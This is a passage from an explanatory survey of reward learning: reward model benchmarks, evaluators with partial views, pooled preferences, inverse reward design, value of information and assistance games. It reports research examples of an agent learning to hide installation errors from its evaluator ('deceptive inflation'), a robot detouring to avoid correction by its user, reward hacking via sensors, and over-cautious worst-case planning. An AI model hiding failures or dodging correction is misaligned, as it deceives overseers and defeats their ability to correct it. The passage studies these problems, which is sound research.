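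Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts good behaviour in a policy trained with it depends on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on the M-RewardBench benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the policies did, while their accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models whose scores on its own benchmark run from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

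### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still work poorly for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the answers the policy is likely to write get similar scores. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 put three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but training on the first set changes the policy very little.

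They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1 ÷ (variance to the power of 1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model allows fast training because it gives a very high score to a single good answer.

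To test this, they used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained others to imitate it. Some learnt mostly from the policy's own answers, others from a ready-made dataset. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked everything correctly but squeezed the scores together. All the scores were on the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on ready-made answers |
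|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on ready-made answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some imitations worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on ready-made answers. Razin and colleagues note that the negative figure is partly due to including the squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

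Unlike the problem with the compliments, this one only slows learning, since a policy trained on correct scores still moves in the right direction. With the imitations, the true reward stopped rising sooner in long runs and sometimes fell. The reward model trained only on ready-made answers also illustrates the distribution shift. It was the best of the trained models on those answers but the worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with reward models like it learned poorly and tended to pursue false rewards.

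Which reward model works best also depends on how it is used. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the order of the scores affects the pick, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Log loss detects this better than accuracy does, because it penalises reward gaps that are too small to match the annotators' choices. But even a model with perfect log loss would only reproduce the true gaps, and in this experiment the true reward had less variance than any of the models trained to imitate it.

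### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Besides problems with the reward model or training, the annotators' choices can themselves mislead when annotators don't see everything. Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who sees only a log of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule based on that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good a course of action looks to her rather than how good it is.

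One of their examples is an agent that installs software. It can skip a package, try to install it, or try while hiding any error messages. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −3, a failure with a hidden error −4, and skipping the package 0. When the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator sees a 90% chance that the agent skipped it and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so she assigns that log an expected value of −0.4.

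| What the agent does | True expected reward | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.4 |
| Tries, with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, hiding errors | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The agent learns to hide errors because this evaluator's choices favour hiding them. This could happen even if the reward model predicted her choices perfectly. She would prefer to see the error only if she believed that a log with no error message meant a hidden failure more than 75% of the time.

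Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it by more than she would overestimate the best policy. The definition doesn't require intent. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

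"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is actually best. The proof holds under fairly general conditions: the state must fully determine what the evaluator sees, and RLHF must have unlimited data. The result also covers DPO, which is trained on the same choices.

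A system can sometimes do better if it knows what the evaluator saw and believed. In one example, in which the agent writes needlessly long logs to prove that it did the work, the evaluator's choices contain enough information to recover the true rewards. They don't in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Her choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a reward function that assigns a high value to suppressing errors can fit those choices as well as the true one does.

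A system with the right model of the evaluator's view found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method also requires someone to specify what evaluators believe about things they can't see, which is much harder for real people than for simulated ones.

### Pooling people who want different things

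A reward model usually learns from the choices of many annotators, and its inputs don't identify who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was given.

They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and value advice about the grant at 0 and other advice at 1. The other 20% value advice about the grant at 10 and other advice at 0. The average value across all users is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for advice about the grant and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for other advice, so the chatbot should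 mention the grant.

But 80% of the comparisons favour advice that leaves out the grant. The reward model predicts that share exactly by scoring such advice ln 4, about 1.4, higher than advice that mentions the grant. If the starting model was equally likely to give either kind of advice and λ is 0.1, the trained chatbot leaves out the grant about a million times for each time it mentions it.

More data wouldn't help. If the advice were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would be 0.4 and the chatbot would be right to leave it out, but every comparison would have the same result as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such pooled comparisons, because they don't show how much people care.

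With more than two options, the result need not even follow the majority. The learned scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that goes by how often an option beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of users like long answers best, then short ones, then jokes. The other 40% like short answers best, then jokes, then long ones. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give these predictions:

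| Comparison | Users who prefer the first option | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Long or short | 60% | 42% |
| Long or joke | 60% | 78% |
| Short or joke | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers long answers to each alternative, but long answers win only 60% of their comparisons on average, while short answers win 70%, so the reward model ranks short answers highest. Without jokes among the options, it would have ranked long answers highest. Annotators can also manipulate the ranking by lying. If the 60% who prefer long answers claimed to prefer jokes to short answers, long answers would win.

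Pooling is not always harmful. When the hidden differences amount to random noise that is the same for every option, the scores rank the options correctly. Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences than averaging does. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

They also tested pooling on real data, a set of comparisons from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half separately and on both together. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer.

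| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a wide range when the annotators' aims conflict. In one version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. These figures are for reward models, which the researchers did not use to train chatbots.

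### How developers use preference data in 2026

Developers still collect comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes paying crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the card, the later stages of training aim to make the model behave in line with the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra includes changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements in alignment. None of these statements shows how much a model's behaviour depends on human comparisons.

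*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives more detail about a method that departs from the standard pipeline. The developers use rules or tests to check answers where they can, as in much of mathematics and programming. For everything else, they have replaced the reward model, which outputs a single score, with the language model itself. It judges answers against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small, varied set of human annotations because the model can apply its own reasoning to new cases.

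The judge can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning, and found that their share of correct verdicts was only weakly related to how well the resulting policies performed. A score that also counted the quality of the reasons predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. Rubrics reduce the need to predict annotators' choices, but they require someone to write down what a good answer is, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

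## How can a written reward function be treated as evidence?

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a written objective as evidence of what its designer wants, so that a system can allow for what she left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a designer tries out a reward function in a few environments, changes it until the robot behaves well in them, and stops without testing it anywhere else.

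In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to keep to dirt paths where it can. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she tests it only on those, but the robot then goes somewhere with lava. Alice's reward function is a proxy reward, a written objective that stands in for the one she intended. It has no penalty for lava because she never thought of lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

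Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their alternative to the way people understand speech. A listener usually takes "Some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The robot can likewise consider what Alice would have written if she had wanted it to avoid lava. She might have written the same reward function, since her tests contained no lava to remind her.

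### The model of the designer

The robot needs a human model that covers the writing of reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot behave well in training, as judged by the true reward:

> P(proxy given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the robot's training behaviour under that proxy)

This formula applies the Boltzmann rule to written rewards, as in reward-rational choice, and β represents how good Alice is at designing them. The formula uses only behaviour in the training environment, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there are equally likely, no matter how differently the robot would behave under them elsewhere.

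Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

> P(true reward given proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × true reward of the training behaviour) ÷ Z(true reward)

Z is the sum of the exponentials for all the proxies Alice could have written.

Suppose the robot knows that the gold is worth 10 to Alice and that each square of dirt is worth −1. At first, it thinks a square of grass is equally likely to be worth −1 or −3, and a square of lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. In training, the robot can reach the gold along six squares of dirt or take a short cut across four squares of grass. Alice writes a proxy that values grass at −3 and leaves out lava, in effect valuing it at 0. The robot takes the dirt path.

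If the true penalty for grass is 3, the dirt path is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the short cut is worth 10 − 12 = −2. If the penalty is only 1, the short cut is worth 6. Suppose β is 1 and the robot always takes the best route according to its proxy. The chance that Alice writes a proxy leading to the dirt path is then 99.8% in the first case and 12% in the second. Seeing her write such a proxy therefore raises the probability that the penalty is 3 from 50% to 89%.

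The probabilities for lava don't change. Alice's proxy produces the same behaviour in training whatever she thinks of lava, so all three values explain what she wrote equally well.

### The normalising term

Z matters because it depends on the true reward. Suppose the gold might be worth 100 to Alice instead of 10. Every proxy in the example sends the robot to the gold, so her choice of proxy is no evidence for the higher value. But the exponential on its own would favour that value by a factor of exp(90). Dividing by Z removes this advantage, because Z grows by the same factor.

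This sum, Z, is over possible proxies, whereas the ordinary rescaling in Bayes' rule adds up over possible true rewards. The two are easy to confuse, and a reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, was puzzled until the authors clarified the difference. To compute Z, the robot must work out how it would have behaved in training under each proxy, which means solving a separate planning problem for each one. It then has to redo the sum for each candidate true reward. The example has only six proxies and two routes, but with continuous weights on dozens of features, the number of proxies is infinite.

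Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies, works out the robot's behaviour under each, and sums over them. They found that including the candidate true reward in the sum helped. The second sums over the trajectories possible in training instead of over proxies, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from the demonstrations. The more reliable the robot assumes Alice is as a designer, the larger β is.

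### Planning with an uncertain reward

The robot now comes to a place where lava lies between it and the gold. It can go straight across two squares of dirt and one of lava, or go around on six squares of dirt.

| True value of lava | Probability | Going across | Going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 8 | 4 |
| +10 | 1/3 | 18 | 4 |
| Average | | 8 | 4 |
| Worst case | | −2 | 4 |

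A robot that follows the proxy reward function literally crosses the lava, because the proxy gives lava a reward of 0. A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior also crosses, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell says that, for all the robot knows, the lava could be a magic carpet that takes it straight to the gold. Inverse reward design (IRD) makes the robot uncertain about lava, but the robot avoids lava only if its planner also avoids uncertainty.

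Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a planner that plans for the worst case. It draws a set of reward functions from the posterior, finds the lowest reward each trajectory gets under any of them, and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward is highest. Here that means going round. They also tried a stricter version that takes the worst case separately at every step. This version is more cautious because it can combine the worst features of several reward functions that could not all be true. It also worked better, probably because a small sample may not include a single reward function that gives every terrain a low reward.

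Arbitrary constants in the inferred rewards can make worst-case planning fail, though they don't affect averaging. Like scores learnt from comparisons, the rewards inferred from Alice's proxy are fixed only up to an added constant, so each reward function in the sample may include a different one. Suppose the robot draws one reward function with lava at −10 and another with lava at 0, and the second includes a constant of −20. Going across is worth −2 under the first and −12 under the second, while going round is worth 4 and −16. The worst case for going across is −12, which is better than −16 for going round, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell recalls on AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely because of such constants.

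To prevent this, the designer picks a reference point that must have the same value under every reward function. This choice also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot tries to repeat what it would have done in training. The second choice worked best for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who think this was because their test maps resembled the training map. Someone has to choose the robot's fallback behaviour in advance, because uncertainty alone does not determine it.

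### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning with robots that followed the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which each kind entered the lava.

In the simplest setting, the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain but had no evidence about its value. Another setting represented reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what its designer wanted, like a vacuum cleaner that throws out dust to suck it up again. The robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that literally follows a proxy based on the first sensor may head for the lava.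 With IRD, the robot allows for the possibility that Alice meant the other sensor, because a proxy based on it would have worked equally well in training. Risk-averse planning then sends the robot to a target that both sensors recognise.

IRD reduced both problems, but these settings gave the robot an unrealistically convenient view of the world. In two harder settings, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers. The proxy was meant to score the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one of these settings, the researchers fitted a linear formula for the scores to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and IRD worked about as well as before. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as target, dirt or grass, and attached the scores to its labels. This setting was much harder for all the methods. Because the classifier has no label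 for lava, it has a fair chance of labeling some lava square as the target, and the robot then plans with the wrong label.

The experiments couldn't show the downside of caution, because lava was the only new terrain and a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would also have done well. The comparison also changed both the interpretation of the proxy and how the planner handled risk. One NIPS reviewer called the test problems "simple toy MDPs", suitable as illustrations, and wanted to see a real task with a reward obtained from a person. In Lavaland, the researchers drew the proxies at random or chose them themselves.

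### When the designer model or the record is wrong

To interpret Alice's proxy, the robot has to predict what she would have written if she had wanted something else. It also needs a record of the environments she considered and a world model good enough to predict its own behaviour in them. Mistakes in the prediction, the record and the world model have different effects.

A wrong β mainly affects what the robot believes about things Alice tested. If she is a careless designer and β should be 0.1, her proxy raises the probability that the penalty for grass is 3 to only 59%, not 89%. The uncertainty about lava is the same for any β, because the training environment contained no lava.

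The record of environments matters much more for lava. Suppose it wrongly lists the map with the lava as one where Alice also tried her proxy. Her proxy sends the robot across, so the robot concludes that she watched it cross and was satisfied. With β at 1, the probability that lava is worth −10 drops from 33% to about 0.25%. If the planner then draws 20 reward functions from the posterior, there is a 95% chance that none of them treats lava as dangerous, in which case the robot crosses. If Alice did test the proxy on lava but the record omits the test, the robot is too cautious, because it distrusts a value she had checked.

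Engineers can log the environments in which they test a reward function. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a company that builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and has its engineers adjust a household robot's reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. He also describes a second interpretation, in which the relevant environment is the kind the designer had in mind, which is not logged. Designers also choose test environments partly to show what they care about, and he notes that IRD does not use this information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment. Under IRD, the proxy instead depends on the environment where the designer tested it, which is how the robot can infer where the proxy is reliable.

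The robot's list of possible reward functions can be wrong too. In the lava example, the proxy contains no information about lava, so the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. If the prior had assumed that lava could be no worse than −1, crossing would have been worth at least 7, and even the risk-averse robot would have crossed. A NIPS reviewer asked what to do about the prior, and there is no general answer. Hadfield-Menell says on AXRP that a normal distribution was a convenient choice, and that a better prior would allow more for rare disasters. He sees risk aversion as a way to build in this knowledge without specifying the disasters.

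A robot whose list of possible reward functions omits the right one can become confident in a wrong answer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) simulated designers whose values depended on combinations of features, but had the system assume that each feature counted separately. The system became very sure of its conclusions but performed badly in new environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their designer model, like the usual model of annotators, treats errors as random, so it can't represent an engineer who always underrates the same danger.

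### Why caution can go too far

A robot that plans for the worst case treats every unfamiliar thing as a threat. If lava is worth +10 in the example, the robot gets 4 by going round it when it could have got 18 by crossing. If there is no way round and staying put is worth 0, the robot stays put, because crossing could score −2. A household robot with the same planner might refuse to enter any room with a kind of flooring its designers hadn't tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had never seen one, and suggest that it should ask its designer further questions.

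Treating a written reward function as evidence also makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, compares a text editor that does exactly what he types with a search engine that guesses what he meant, and finds the editor much easier to reason about. Hadfield-Menell replies that a system that follows its reward literally in a complex setting is often predictably bad. With IRD, the designer can make part of the behaviour predictable by choosing the fallback.

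### Getting more evidence from the designer

Mindermann and colleagues use an example to show a limit of the original method, IRD. Alice programs an assistant to book flights and adjusts its reward function until it picks the best flight in training, a non-stop one for $7. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. IRD can be used to infer that the $7 flight is the best of those on offer, but not how she ranks the others. Their system therefore has her choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would lead the assistant to book an overnight flight for $6, and the other a daytime flight for $8. She picks the second. If the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

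The system offers the designer the reward functions it expects to learn most from. To find them, it compares its own uncertainty about her answer with how uncertain she would be herself. It would learn little from a question she would answer almost at random. The designer can also set the weights of one or a few features while the system fixes the rest, which lets her choose among many reward functions at once.

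Mindermann and colleagues tested this on 100 imaginary flights described by 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Asking designers to choose from a small set of reward functions led to better performance in new environments than the original IRD after as few as five answers, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the questions well improved performance further. But the simulated designers answered using the same formula and the same β that the system used to interpret their answers, so its model of the designer was exactly right. The researchers acknowledge that no choice between reward functions could reveal the value of lava if the training environment had none.

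In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system proposes new environments instead. The designer writes a reward function, the system finds an environment that would reveal a lot about what she wants, and she revises the function to work there too. Each round adds an environment to the record, and her revision counts as further evidence about her values. The current reward function often fails in the proposed environments. In a driving simulator, the automated car crashed in one that did not look difficult, a nearly empty road with two other cars.

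He and Dragan then had 14 robotics experts from their institution design rewards for a car that had to merge into the left-hand lane. The researchers counted collisions, driving off the road and other violations in environments held back for testing. Rewards designed with the system's suggestions led to fewer violations on average than those designed with random environments or with environments that looked hardest. Some of the failures the system found, such as the car narrowly avoiding a collision, broke none of the researchers' rules.

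This means the designer doesn't have to think of as much, but the system can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that a robot can still fail unexpectedly if its environment differs drastically from the simulated ones. If the simulator for Alice's robot had no lava, the system could not prompt her to account for it.

Other extensions combine several pieces of evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then uses IRD to merge them. Writing separate rewards is easier than finding one that works everywhere. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the method of Mindermann and colleagues with a planner that strongly favors certainty.

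### Rewards for language models, and rewards written by them

Recent work on language models cites the 2017 paper. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of grid worlds for studying AI safety, and *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) covers rewards that a language model helps to design for groups of cooperating agents. These citations do not show that the method works at the scale of language models. The method has to predict behaviour under rewards that nobody used, which would be a serious obstacle at that scale. In Lavaland, this means solving the same small map many times, but for a language model an exact calculation would require a separate training run for every alternative reward. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the Bayesian inference available at the time could not track such uncertainty for systems powerful enough to pose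 a threat.

A simpler use of the idea might still help. The rubrics that DeepSeek's developers write for judging answers are proxies in the IRD sense, and the prompts they use to check the results correspond to the training environment. If the developers record those prompts, a system could flag requests unlike any of them, because for such requests the rubric is weak evidence of what the developers want.

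When a language model writes the reward function, the designer model has to describe how that language model writes rewards. If the language model revised the function based on how agents behaved in a simulator, the record should include the simulator. If it worked only from a person's written description, neither the person nor the language model tested the function, so nothing supports the assumption that it produces good behaviour in training.

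## Does a value-learning agent have reason to ask?

Mindermann and colleagues programmed their flight-booking assistant to question its designer. An agent that learns about values while it acts might also ask without being programmed to, if asking raised its score. Whether it does depends on how it scores its own future actions, and some learning agents would take extra steps to avoid correction.

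Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows this with a delivery robot in "IRL and VOI", an essay on Arbital (VOI is short for value of information). The robot has picked up an item from a shop. It is 60% confident that the user wants it at home and 40% confident that she wants it at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and if she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will tell it.

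Suppose the robot picks the reward function that best explains what it has seen and maximises it. Its best guess is that she wants the delivery at home, so it scores a home delivery at 1 and an office delivery at 0. If it avoids the restaurant, it will deliver to her home and score 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that she will send it to the office, which scores 0 under the reward function it is maximising now. Its expected score would then be 0.6, so it would take a detour to stay out of her sight even if the detour lowered its score by up to 0.4.

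Averaging the two reward functions doesn't solve the problem. With today's probabilities as weights, home scores 0.6 and office 0.4. Avoiding her gives 0.6, and meeting her gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot is still using today's scores for a delivery it will make with better information. If it scores the delivery by what it will believe after meeting her, it expects a score of 1 from meeting her, because it will go to the right place. It would then accept a loss of up to 0.4 to find her.

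| How the robot scores the delivery | Avoids the user | Meets the user |
|---|---|---|
| By its best guess today | 1 | 0.6 |
| By today's average of both guesses | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| By what it will believe at the time | 0.6 | 1 |

The gain in the last row is the value of information:

> value of asking = expected reward of the best action after the answer − expected reward of the best action now

Leaving aside the time and effort involved, the expected value of asking can't be negative for an agent that interprets answers correctly, since it can always act as if it hadn't asked. The value is zero if no answer would change what the agent does. An agent that acts therefore has reason to learn about people's values where they affect its decisions, even if its training neglected them.

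### Christiano's two remedies

One remedy is for the robot to learn the user's preferences about how it does the task as well as about the outcome. If asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it, the user would obviously say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where she wants her parcel. Christiano notes that what the robot learns is then closer to a set of robust instructions than to her values in the strict sense, since she has no fundamental interest in how the robot works.

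The other remedy is to give the robot a fixed but indirect definition of what is valuable, so that only its factual beliefs change. Christiano takes this idea from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores a whole history of what the agent observes and does. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent chooses by looking through every possible future history and weighing each utility function by the probability it would have if that history came about.

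> value of an action = sum over histories h of P(h given the action) × [sum over utility functions U of P(U given h) × U(h)]

The history h has to include future observations. If the agent conditions only on the past, it becomes the robot that avoids the restaurant.

Christiano finds the indirect definition more intuitively attractive, and it is fairly easy to implement in simple domains. But in general, no robot can compute the probabilities exactly, and the definition raises awkward questions about how to combine conflicting utility functions. Learning preferences about process seems more ad hoc to him, but it works more easily with limited memory and approximate reasoning. He thinks both approaches are viable and that a system needs at least one.

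Dewey's formula also depends heavily on the rule for P(U given h). Suppose the robot asks "Home as usual?" and the user, deep in conversation, nods at whatever it says. A correct rule leaves the probability of home at 60%, because she would have nodded either way. A rule that treats every nod as reliable raises it to 100%, so the robot expects a perfect score from asking, even though the answer gives it no information. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out the conditions under which some agents have a motive to steer which values they end up with, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

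### A game with a shared reward

So far the user has only supplied evidence, but she can also choose to make herself easier to understand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The game is an MDP in which both players act, and its reward function has a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. Such games are now called assistance games.

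A robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to copy someone's morning routine might try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot is instead rewarded when the person gets coffee. Because they share this reward, the person has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

Their example involves paperclips and staples. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot, which expects her to choose the more valuable option, infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of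 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

When both players play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). If she were acting only for herself, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, which violates the usual assumption that a demonstration shows the best way to do the task.

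They tested this in simulation on a grid with several areas of high reward. The human steered for the first half of the game, then the robot inferred the reward function and acted alone from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learnt little beyond where the maximum was. A teaching demonstrator also visited the other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with 3 or 10 features, teaching led to lower regret and a more accurate inferred reward than expert demonstration. The robot learnt best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations.

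The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, which real people don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the best pair of strategies assumes perfect coordination in advance. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes an extreme case in which the human uses left and right turns in a maze as a binary code for her preferences. She could convey any amount of information this way, but if the robot used a slightly different code, it might do the opposite of what she wants. If the robot simply copied her route, she would convey less, but its mistakes would be less severe.

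### Assistance with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about a reward function quickly becomes intractable. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The assistant can't ask anything in words, so it has to learn from watching the human and from having its mistakes undone.

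A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learnt to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts the human's next move, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. Training minimises log loss on the true house plans, which the simulator has on record, but nobody has such a record of what people value.

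| Assistant | Human actions needed | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

These results are for simulated humans, but real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

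The assistant also needed a human model to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, using recordings of five people. Some of their results bear directly on predictive accuracy:

| Human model | Log loss on real players' actions | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds as well as it can | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
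| Imitates and also plans | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The imitator had the lowest log loss when predicting single actions, so choosing by log loss alone would have favored it. But its small errors accumulated, and it fell well behind real players. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the pace much more realistic, and models with planning seemed to produce the best assistants.

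### Language models that decide whether to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, generates several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after asking than by acting at once. It asks only if that improvement is larger than the penalty for asking.

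This differs from asking whatever would reduce uncertainty most. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

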